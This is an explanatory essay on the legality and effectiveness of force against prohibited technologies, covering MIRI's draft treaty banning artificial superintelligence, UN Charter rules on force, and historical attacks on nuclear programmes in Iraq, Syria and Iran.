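# Using force to stop a prohibited technology: law, ethics and the historical record

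## What is a protective action against a prohibited technology?

States have agreed to ban some dangerous technologies outright and to limit who may hold others. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, let five nuclear-armed states keep their weapons, while every other member gave up the right to acquire any and kept access to civilian nuclear power in exchange. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 members without exception. A non-proliferation regime consists of a treaty of this kind, a treaty body that checks compliance (such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, for nuclear material), export controls on the ingredients, and whatever penalties states are willing to impose.

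A state can defeat such a regime by cheating, staying out or leaving. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT. North Korea joined, withdrew, and tested a bomb in 2006. A few times, governments have responded to a suspected weapons programme with sabotage or air strikes, although neither the NPT nor the Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause allowing members to do this.

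In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft agreement that would prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article 12 would let member states take "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build it. A protective action in this sense is a coercive measure (sabotage, seizure or attack) that a state takes to stop a prohibited development. The idea also applies to any other prohibited technology, meaning one whose development an international agreement forbids or restricts.

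The draft exists in two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The two versions differ most in who sits on the governing council and how it votes.

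### The usual ladder of responses

A government that suspects a breach normally starts by asking the other state for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, that state has ten days to answer. MIRI's drafters copied this procedure and shortened it, as they explain on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the next step is inspection. Members of the convention can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any place under another member's control. The IAEA once demanded a special inspection in North Korea after it received intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

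The next step is sanctions, which the executive council of the Chemical Weapons Convention can recommend. The UN Security Council can make them binding on all UN members, because Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions. The Council restated this obligation in its resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Security Council resolutions against North Korea include economic sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, but the country has kept its weapons programme. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) observed that compliance with these measures is widespread, although some countries have violated them.

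Governments can also respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful. A state might, for example, stop honouring a trade agreement with the violator until the violation ends. JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025), a commentary on the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June of that year, treats force as the last step, after peaceful dispute settlement and economic sanctions have failed. It also criticises the United States for striking without the Security Council, arguing that this weakens both the Council and the NPT.

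Force differs from the lower steps because the UN Charter forbids it. Article 2(4) bars UN members from the "threat or use of force" against one another. This ban is usually said to have two exceptions, although one speaker in the UN Security Council's debate on Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, called self-defence the only one. *The Legality of an Attack against Iranian Nuclear Facilities*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists both: authorisation by the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members can veto, and self-defence under Article 51 "where an armed attack occurs". An armed attack is a grave use of force, so a border scuffle may not qualify. Lawyers dispute whether a state may also use force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun (anticipatory self-defence). Preventive force, against a danger that may arise later, is even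 harder to justify.

All of this belongs to the law on resorting to force, which governs whether a state may fight. A separate law on conducting attacks governs what it may hit and how much harm to civilians it may cause, and binds both sides regardless of who was entitled to fight. Complying with one body of law does not excuse breaking the other, so a state acting in lawful self-defence still commits a war crime if it deliberately bombs a hospital. An air strike on a data centre would have to satisfy both.

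### Article XII, clause by clause

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, controls AI mainly by controlling computing power. It would ban any training run, the process that sets a model's internal parameters, above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of the computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. States would also have to restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much computation to train.

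In the declaration that opens Article XII, the parties would recognise that the development of ASI anywhere on earth threatens all of them, that Article 51 of the Charter gives states a right to self-defence, and that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". Whether states can widen their right to use force by agreeing to such a declaration is a separate legal question. The declaration bases protective actions on self-defence rather than on the Charter's other exception, Security Council authorisation. An appeal to the Council appears only later in the article, among the steps to try before protective action.

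Under paragraph 2, a member may act where there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at ASI in breach of the agreement. The target may be a member, a non-member or a private company. The agreement does not define credible evidence, but Article II makes intent much easier to prove. It treats AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer had in mind. This presumption would cover a firm that secretly trained an oversized translation model. It would apparently not cover a government that hid a warehouse of idle chips, because that would breach the rules on declaring chips but its accusers would still need evidence of what the chips were for.

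The limits can also change quickly. If inaction would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty body's technical staff may change the training thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days without the council's approval. A legal training run could therefore become presumptive evidence of an ASI project within a day.

Paragraph 2 uses "imminently" to describe the start of prohibited work, whereas the law of self-defence uses it to describe an attack that is about to happen. Prohibited work might start months or years before a dangerous system exists, or never lead to one, so the opening declaration has to treat the development itself as the threat.

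Even with credible evidence, a protective action must be "necessary and proportionate", and members "should" use it only as a last resort. They are first to try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the draft, describes this as a duty to refrain from force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives. The article is looser, because it requires a state to have tried other approaches but does not oblige it to wait until they fail or until the Security Council replies.

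The order also does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The drafters define neither term, and they justify pre-emptive action by the speed of the threat. A government that accepts their account of the danger could plausibly regard most advanced violations as time-sensitive. The exemption may be unavoidable, since a large training run could finish while sanctions were still being negotiated, but it leaves the last-resort rule weakest in the cases where a state would be most inclined to strike.

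Paragraph 3 lists what a member may do:

- sabotage AI development through cyber operations;
- intercept or seize chip clusters;
- disable or destroy AI hardware by military action;
- physically disable facilities or assets that directly enable AI development.

The list is open-ended ("measures such as"), but every item on it concerns hardware, facilities or other assets, and none mentions attacks on researchers. Paragraph 4 requires members to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That qualification is broad, but it could not override the law on conducting attacks, which would still apply to any strike.

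The permitted aims of a protective action are narrower than the permitted means. Under paragraph 5, a state may not use a protective action as a pretext to take territory, change a regime, extract resources or pursue wider military objectives. The clause rules out annexation and permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation, which a state might claim to need while it dismantles a large site. The acting state must also publish a statement when it begins or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set out the conditions for stopping, and commit the state to stopping once the target meets them. This public commitment tells the target how to end the attack and lets everyone else hold the attacker to its stated terms.

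A protective action ends when any one of three things happens: the coalition of member states certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips and assets, or the acting state itself decides that the threat has abated. Certification may be flawed because, under the November paper, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If that body issues the certificate, a council member carrying out an attack could block the finding that would oblige it to stop.

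In paragraph 8, members promise not to regard "measured" protective actions as provocative, not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions, and not to treat actions that meet the article's requirements as aggression or as a justification for force. This binds even a member whose data centre another member has just bombed, though it could argue that the raid failed the requirements and so the promise does not cover it. Non-members have made no such promise and keep whatever rights they had. Under Article XV, a member that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains open to protective actions afterwards.

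The executive council reviews each protective action afterward. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond with the measures available against any other violation.

### Who decides

Article XII does not require a vote before a strike. It permits "a State Party", in the singular, to act, so a single government may judge the evidence, conclude that nothing else will work and attack. Before a strike, the council can find a violation under Article XI and then demand extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or "recommend" that members take protective actions. A recommendation would lend an attack some legitimacy, but a member does not need one. The council conducts the review after the strike.

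The drafters set short deadlines because they hope that governments will wait for the council. A member accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If doubts remain, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the accused state took all the time allowed, inspectors would enter the building after about six days, plus the time the council spent deliberating, for which the November paper sets no deadline. Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that no agreement can stop a party from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

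### Fifteen members or two

The text of *Article XII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website matches the November paper almost word for word, but the institutions around it are different.

| | Book website | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China at first; others may join |
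| Ordinary decisions | Majority, with two-thirds of members present | Consensus |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Review of a protective action | Council, which reports to a conference of all parties | Council alone |

Under the website's model, the great powers have guaranteed seats but no veto. If the United States bombed a foreign data centre, the other members could outvote it and find the attack unjustified, and the finding would go to a conference in which every party has a vote. Under the November paper, the same finding would seem to need American consent. Inspecting a suspicious site in China would likewise need China's agreement. If China refused, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence, anything the technical body's monitoring had found, and its right to act alone under Article XII. The consensus rule thus protects the two leading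 AI powers from hostile majorities, but it also makes unilateral action more likely in a dispute between them.

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states must approve each change. They also expect the United States and China to rely on their own verification whatever the treaty body does, and the draft requires the technical body to share everything it learns with both governments. The council may grow, though MIRI's summary describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

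### Why the drafters put the threat in writing

An agreement on AI could omit all this. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a ban with the same initial ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but no clause on force. Members would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, maintain emergency plans for halting AI development, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means under Article 33 of the Charter. Further enforcement would depend largely on an international agency that the parties promise to negotiate later.

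Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit, but they give two reasons for stating it. The first is deterrence, which they call "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". A government is less likely to start a forbidden project if it knows beforehand how others will respond. They are thinking particularly of a leader who wrongly believes that ASI would be beneficial and so is not deterred by its danger. The second reason is restraint. An agreement that mentions force can also specify when force is acceptable and guard against misuse, whereas an implicit threat comes with no public statement, limits on aims or review.

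MIRI adds in its summary that states which grasp the danger may attack ASI projects with or without a treaty. On this view, the agreement makes war less likely by offering verification, dispute settlement and an orderly exit as alternatives, and Article XII covers the cases where those fail. The summary says both that the article "acknowledges the right of states" to conduct narrow operations and that it "authorizes" them. The difference matters in law because "acknowledges" assumes that states already have the right, while "authorizes" implies that the treaty can create it.

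The argument from restraint is stronger than the argument from deterrence, because a treaty that never mentioned force could not contain the limits in paragraphs 4 to 7. The drafters argue that a written threat deters better than an implicit one, but they offer no evidence for this. They cite sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iraq and Iran as precedents, but caution that precedent shows only that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will succeed. Making the threat public also creates a legal problem, because Article 2(4) covers threats of force as well as its use.

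On the book's website, the drafters introduce the text by saying they are "not policymakers" and "not well-versed in international law". The November paper has a nearly identical introduction without that sentence. In both, they offer the draft as an illustration and leave the final wording to negotiation and expert review.

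## Did past attacks on weapons programmes stop them?

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran as precedents for Article XII. Neither case was a clear success. Iraq's programme grew after Israel bombed it in 1981, and inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel's 2007 raid, which destroyed a Syrian reactor, is a better example of an attack that worked.

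Judging whether an attack worked requires comparing what the target did afterwards with what it would have done if left alone. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so the argument often depends on technical details, such as how much plutonium a reactor could have made.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium inside a running reactor, and a chemical plant must then extract it. Enriched uranium usually comes from gas centrifuges, machines that raise the share of the isotope U-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90%. A reactor is a large building that aircraft can find and destroy. Centrifuges are small enough to spread across several sites or put underground, and a country that knows how to make them can replace any that are destroyed.

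### Osirak, 1981

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 but was considering nuclear weapons by 1971 because it feared Israel's nuclear weapons. It asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France instead agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, of a type that makes plutonium less efficiently, and a smaller reactor. The two became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

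Israel tried sabotage against Iraq's nuclear programme before it tried bombing. Reiter (2005) reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse in April 1979, damaging both reactor cores before delivery. They may also have murdered three engineers working for the programme. Iranian jets hit the Osirak reactor in September 1980, shortly after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage.

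On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, and Israel lost nobody.

Many politicians have since credited the raid with keeping the bomb from Saddam. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the raid only delayed Iraq, but by just enough to leave it without a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War began, and that postwar sanctions and inspections prevented Iraq from building one later. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett gave the most detailed defence in 2004, arguing that losing the reactor forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which it could not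 master in time.

Reiter disputes that the attack delayed the programme. He starts with how much plutonium the reactor could have produced, for which the estimates he collected vary widely. Even an advanced bomb design needs about 5 kg of plutonium. The table shows how long the reactor would have taken to produce that much under each estimate, ignoring the effect of inspections.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
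|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2½ months |

The CIA thought that Iraq could produce 10 kg of plutonium a year by surrounding the reactor core with a blanket of uranium, but that it would struggle to hide the blanket from the IAEA or the French. The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical and expected Iraq to need 10 to 30 years to produce enough for one warhead.

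Reiter's case depends more on inspections than on physics. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors came every two to four weeks. The work would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France, the only supplier, could have stopped sending it. France was already trying to replace the original weapons-grade fuel with a low-enriched kind unsuitable for bombs. Critics replied that Iraq could shut inspectors out, as it did for several months after the Iranian raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

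After the raid on Osirak, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT as cover, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. Meanwhile, the KGB taught Iraqi engineers to disperse buildings and mask their heat. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

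After the 2003 invasion, the official American investigators of Iraq's weapons reached a similar view. They concluded that the raid, and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor, "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She also found, as Tamsett had argued, that the raid pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite this and gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later.

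Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about whether Iraq was already using Osirak to pursue a bomb when Israel attacked it. Reiter treats the reactor as part of an existing weapons effort and reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. His source for the order is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggeration. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how, which it could use later if it obtained a better reactor beyond the reach of inspectors. If she is right, the raid turned a vague ambition into a funded project, but if Iraq had already decided to build a bomb, the raid mainly changed how it tried to do so and how much it spent.

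There is good evidence that the raid hardened Iraq's resolve, but it does not establish how large the programme would have become without the raid. The programme expanded during an eight-year war with Iran, which gave Saddam separate reasons to want a bomb. Much of the testimony also comes from scientists writing two decades later, although their accounts of Jafar's release and Saddam's orders tie the change closely to the raid.

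Barak's figure of 15 years is much harder to defend. It includes years after 1991, when war and compulsory UN disarmament held Iraq back, rather than the loss of Osirak. Pollack's version is more plausible, but it assumes that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 without the attack. Reiter doubts this even on generous assumptions about plutonium, because in 1991 Iraqi engineers had still not solved basic problems of bomb design, such as how to make the explosive lenses that compress the core.

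### Al Kibar, 2007

Osirak was under international inspection, so Reiter could argue that a peaceful alternative to bombing already existed. But Syria had hidden its reactor from the IAEA. It was building the reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help.

The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked the United States to destroy Syria's reactor. George W. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been easy, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". Israel carried out the bombing in September 2007, before the reactor began operating. The number of casualties is unconfirmed. Fuhrmann recounts that the raid heavily damaged the plant and that Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. Few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria did not retaliate.

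Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence when Israel bombed Syria's reactor, has claimed that neither Iraq nor Syria fully resumed its programme after an Israeli raid. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this for Iraq, citing Braut-Hegghammer's findings. The claim is much better supported for Syria, which is not known to have rebuilt the reactor.

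Nobody can say how long the raid alone would have held Syria back, because civil war broke out in 2011 and the government soon lost control of much of the country, including the area around Al Kibar. But Syria made no visible attempt to restart the programme in the four years between the raid and the war. The programme depended on one site and one foreign partner, and other governments were watching both after the raid.

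### Stuxnet

Software sabotage can delay a programme without killing anyone. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and caused no known deaths. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran took roughly 1,000 of its almost 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service, and outside analysts think the worm was probably responsible. Whether such an operation counts as a use of force is a separate legal question.

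Estimates of the delay differ, partly because breaking machines does not necessarily reduce output. Officials in the Obama administration put the setback from the wider cyber campaign at 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and that its output of enriched uranium rose over the same period. In their view, Stuxnet at most slowed the programme's growth. Engineers may also have lost time searching for faults in their own equipment, and production figures would not capture that loss.

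Any effect the attacks had was temporary. A 2015 agreement did more to restrain Iran, by limiting enrichment to 3.67% and opening its plants to close inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then expanded enrichment well beyond its earlier levels. The IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, so even before the bombing began, its inspectors did not know how many centrifuges Iran had.

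### Iran, June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning and the visit did not take place. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

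The campaign lasted twelve days, and the United States joined on 22 June by attacking three sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the attacks affected an unfinished reactor at Khondab and seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Thirteen other declared facilities were not affected.

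Iranian officials later counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. These totals cover the whole war, so they do not measure how many people died because of the strikes on the nuclear sites. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, a kind of attack that is not on Article XII's list of permitted measures.

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's own Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days of the American attack, suggested a delay of only months. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rebuilding Iran's industrial enrichment plants could well take years, but how soon it could make one bomb depends more on the uranium it had already enriched than on the buildings.

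The IAEA estimates that Iran held 9,875 kg of enriched uranium on the day the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Most of the work needed to reach weapons grade has already been done by that level, so a small number of centrifuges could finish the job fairly quickly. By the agency's standard, the 60% material would then be enough for ten weapons. In February 2026, eight months after the attacks, the agency and Western governments believed that most of this material was intact, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Diplomats said that Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan that appeared to have escaped destruction.

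Before the attacks, IAEA staff had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily and had verified nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. They stopped when the bombing started, and the agency had withdrawn them from the country by the end of June. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency met in Cairo and agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran let inspectors back into undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones.

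On 20 November, the agency's board passed a resolution demanding full compliance, with 19 of its 35 members in favour (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran declared the same day that the Cairo agreement was over. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked it to let inspectors in to verify the uranium there. Iran replied that normal inspections were "legally untenable" while the threat of attack continued.

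### Iran, from February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a much broader war. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Most of the damage the IAEA could see at the nuclear sites was limited. Satellite images showed damaged entrance buildings at the main Natanz enrichment plant, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr.

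Trump has long said the war was meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. After three months of fighting, the IAEA's overall assessment of the programme had changed little, according to a June report by Shafaq News. Inspectors visited Bushehr at the start of June, but the agency had no access to Iran's other declared facilities and no information about their condition. It could not give the size, composition or location of the uranium stockpile, or say whether Iran was still enriching. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an independent research group in Washington, read the agency's report the same way and drew attention to activity at the Isfahan tunnels.

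An interim deal between the United States and Iran briefly seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. On 24 June Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said the same day that they would do so only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

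By mid-November no final deal was in sight. Trump had just suggested he did not need one, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, while Iran argued that it had no duty to accept full monitoring under threat of attack. The most intense fighting had wound down in April, but the two sides were still exchanging fire. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes an American air strike on an Iranian missile site on 17 November and Iranian drone attacks on Bahrain the same week.

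As of the agency's November report, inspectors had not verified the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or about 8,600 kg of less enriched material. They have visited Bushehr, but it runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and was never the main concern. Even if Iran reopened every site, inspectors would need to reconstruct more than a year of undocumented movements of material. Former officials interviewed for Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* expect this to be difficult and to depend on how much access Iran allows.

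The attacks have probably delayed large-scale enrichment by more than sceptics first thought. According to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), Grossi told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no sign of work to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, though he added that satellites are no substitute for inspectors. Iran's known enrichment plants therefore seem to have been out of action for at least 16 months, already longer than the leaked American estimate. But the attacks have also made it much harder for outsiders to detect a small, hidden effort to turn the surviving uranium into a bomb. No public evidence shows that Iran has started such an effort, but the IAEA cannot rule it out.

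### What the statistical studies found

In 2007, after Israel bombed Al Kibar, the American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to list every known attack on a nuclear programme. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they studied what makes an attack likely, using cases from 1941 to 2000. They counted any state-sanctioned use of force against facilities related to a weapons programme if the aim was to delay a bomb. They also included cases in which governments seriously considered an attack but decided against it.

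One study found that states mostly target countries they have already fought, especially highly autocratic ones whose foreign policy conflicts with their own. The estimate for previous violent conflict was 2.845, almost three times its standard error of 1.006, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the study's code on its data and got the same estimate, but they did not test whether it holds under different modelling choices.

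*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 raids between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime raids delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime raids achieved less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear programme, and set back production by a few months. In 1991 American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but left others untouched, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

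The finding about peacetime raids rests on little evidence. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), a summary of their research for a general audience, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two such raids since 1941, on Osirak and Al Kibar. Historians still dispute the effect of the Osirak raid, and Syria's civil war began before the lasting effect of the Al Kibar raid could be known. The wartime raids were not all independent cases either. Several hit the same Norwegian plant, and others hit the unfinished power station at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy.

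A bigger difficulty is that governments choose which programmes to attack. Israel bombed Iraq and Syria when each had one critical facility and neither was close to a weapon. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994 but held back, in part because it feared the military consequences. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. If governments strike mainly where they expect to succeed with tolerable consequences, past strikes will on average have achieved more than a strike on a harder target would.

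Selection can also make attacks look less effective than they are. Governments are more likely to bomb a rival they think is determined to have nuclear weapons, and such a rival would probably persist even without an attack. Its persistence after a raid is therefore weak evidence that the raid made it more determined. Including attacks that governments considered but rejected helps explain why states strike, but it cannot show what would have happened to China's programme if Kennedy had ordered an attack.

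Fuhrmann and Kreps got one prediction about Iran broadly right. In 2012 they thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran. Israel and Iran exchanged missile strikes for the first time in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites a year later.

### When attacks delay a programme, and when they harden it

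Attacks most clearly delayed programmes when the programme depended on one facility, the attacker knew where it was, and the target country could not easily replace it. Syria's programme met all these conditions. Iraq's plutonium programme did too, but Iraq could also pursue a bomb using enriched uranium and had enough oil money to do so.

Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that a raid can also stigmatise a programme and so frighten off the foreign companies and governments that sell to it. France, for instance, never rebuilt Osirak. But Iraq still bought centrifuge technology from West Germany during the 1980s. Suppliers would matter for a prohibited AI project too, since destroying a chip cluster would achieve little if the owner could buy another.

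Braut-Hegghammer gives a more general account in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state with only a few research facilities may decide after an attack that rebuilding costs too much. A state that can already produce its own bomb material has engineers who know how to replace what it lost, officials and institutions with a stake in doing so, and, after the attack, a stronger reason to want a deterrent. Between these extremes she expects mixed results, since a raid makes a bomb both more expensive and more attractive. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to support a stronger claim.

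Iran's programme in 2025 belonged near the advanced end of her scale, and some of the pessimists' expectations have proved correct. The programme was spread over many sites, its most valuable material survived, and Iran shut the inspectors out. But Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected Iran to rebuild fairly quickly, and at the known sites it has not done so. Iran may be holding back for fear of another attack, in which case the delay would last only as long as the United States and Israel are willing to keep bombing. It may also be working somewhere that satellites cannot see.

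Braut-Hegghammer thinks that repeated strikes are not a lasting solution and that an attack needs to come with an offer that addresses the target's fears. Otherwise its leaders learn that they are vulnerable without a bomb and gain nothing by giving up their programme. She cites the 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. The example is weaker than she suggests, because the agreement later collapsed and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Still, the freeze lasted for years without an attack, and inspectors could monitor it.

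Kreps and Fuhrmann observe that the attacks which delayed proliferation came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when an attacker has the least support in international law. This is the most awkward finding for anyone drafting a rule about protective actions, because a government that waits for a stronger legal case will probably face a programme with more sites, more trained people and more material to hide. Article XII is meant to avoid this dilemma by allowing members to act when prohibited work is about to begin, long before it produces anything dangerous.

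## What force can the UN Security Council authorise?

A government that attacks a weapons programme early has a weak claim to self-defence, because nobody has attacked it yet. The UN Charter, however, lets the Security Council authorise force against a danger before any armed attack. No state seriously disputes that such force is lawful, but getting the Council to agree to it is difficult.

### Chapter VII

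Chapter VII of the Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Chapter VII* page, gives the Council its powers to compel states. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". A threat alone is enough, and the Charter does not define the term.

The Council can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. An embargo on AI chips would clearly qualify. Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land if the Council considers that the milder measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council therefore does not have to try sanctions first if it judges that they would fail. Article XII of the MIRI draft makes a similar exception for emergencies, but leaves the judgement to a single government.

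The Charter's drafters expected members to make troops available to the Council under special agreements. No member has ever concluded one, so the Council instead authorises willing governments to use force, usually by permitting "all necessary means". Those governments choose the targets and decide when to stop, unless the resolution limits them.

The Council has used Article 39 broadly. In resolution 1441 (2002) it recognised that Iraq's defiance and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace. In 2013 it determined that the use of chemical weapons anywhere was such a threat, and in 2014 it made the same finding about an Ebola outbreak in Africa. It could treat an ASI project the same way if enough members wanted to.

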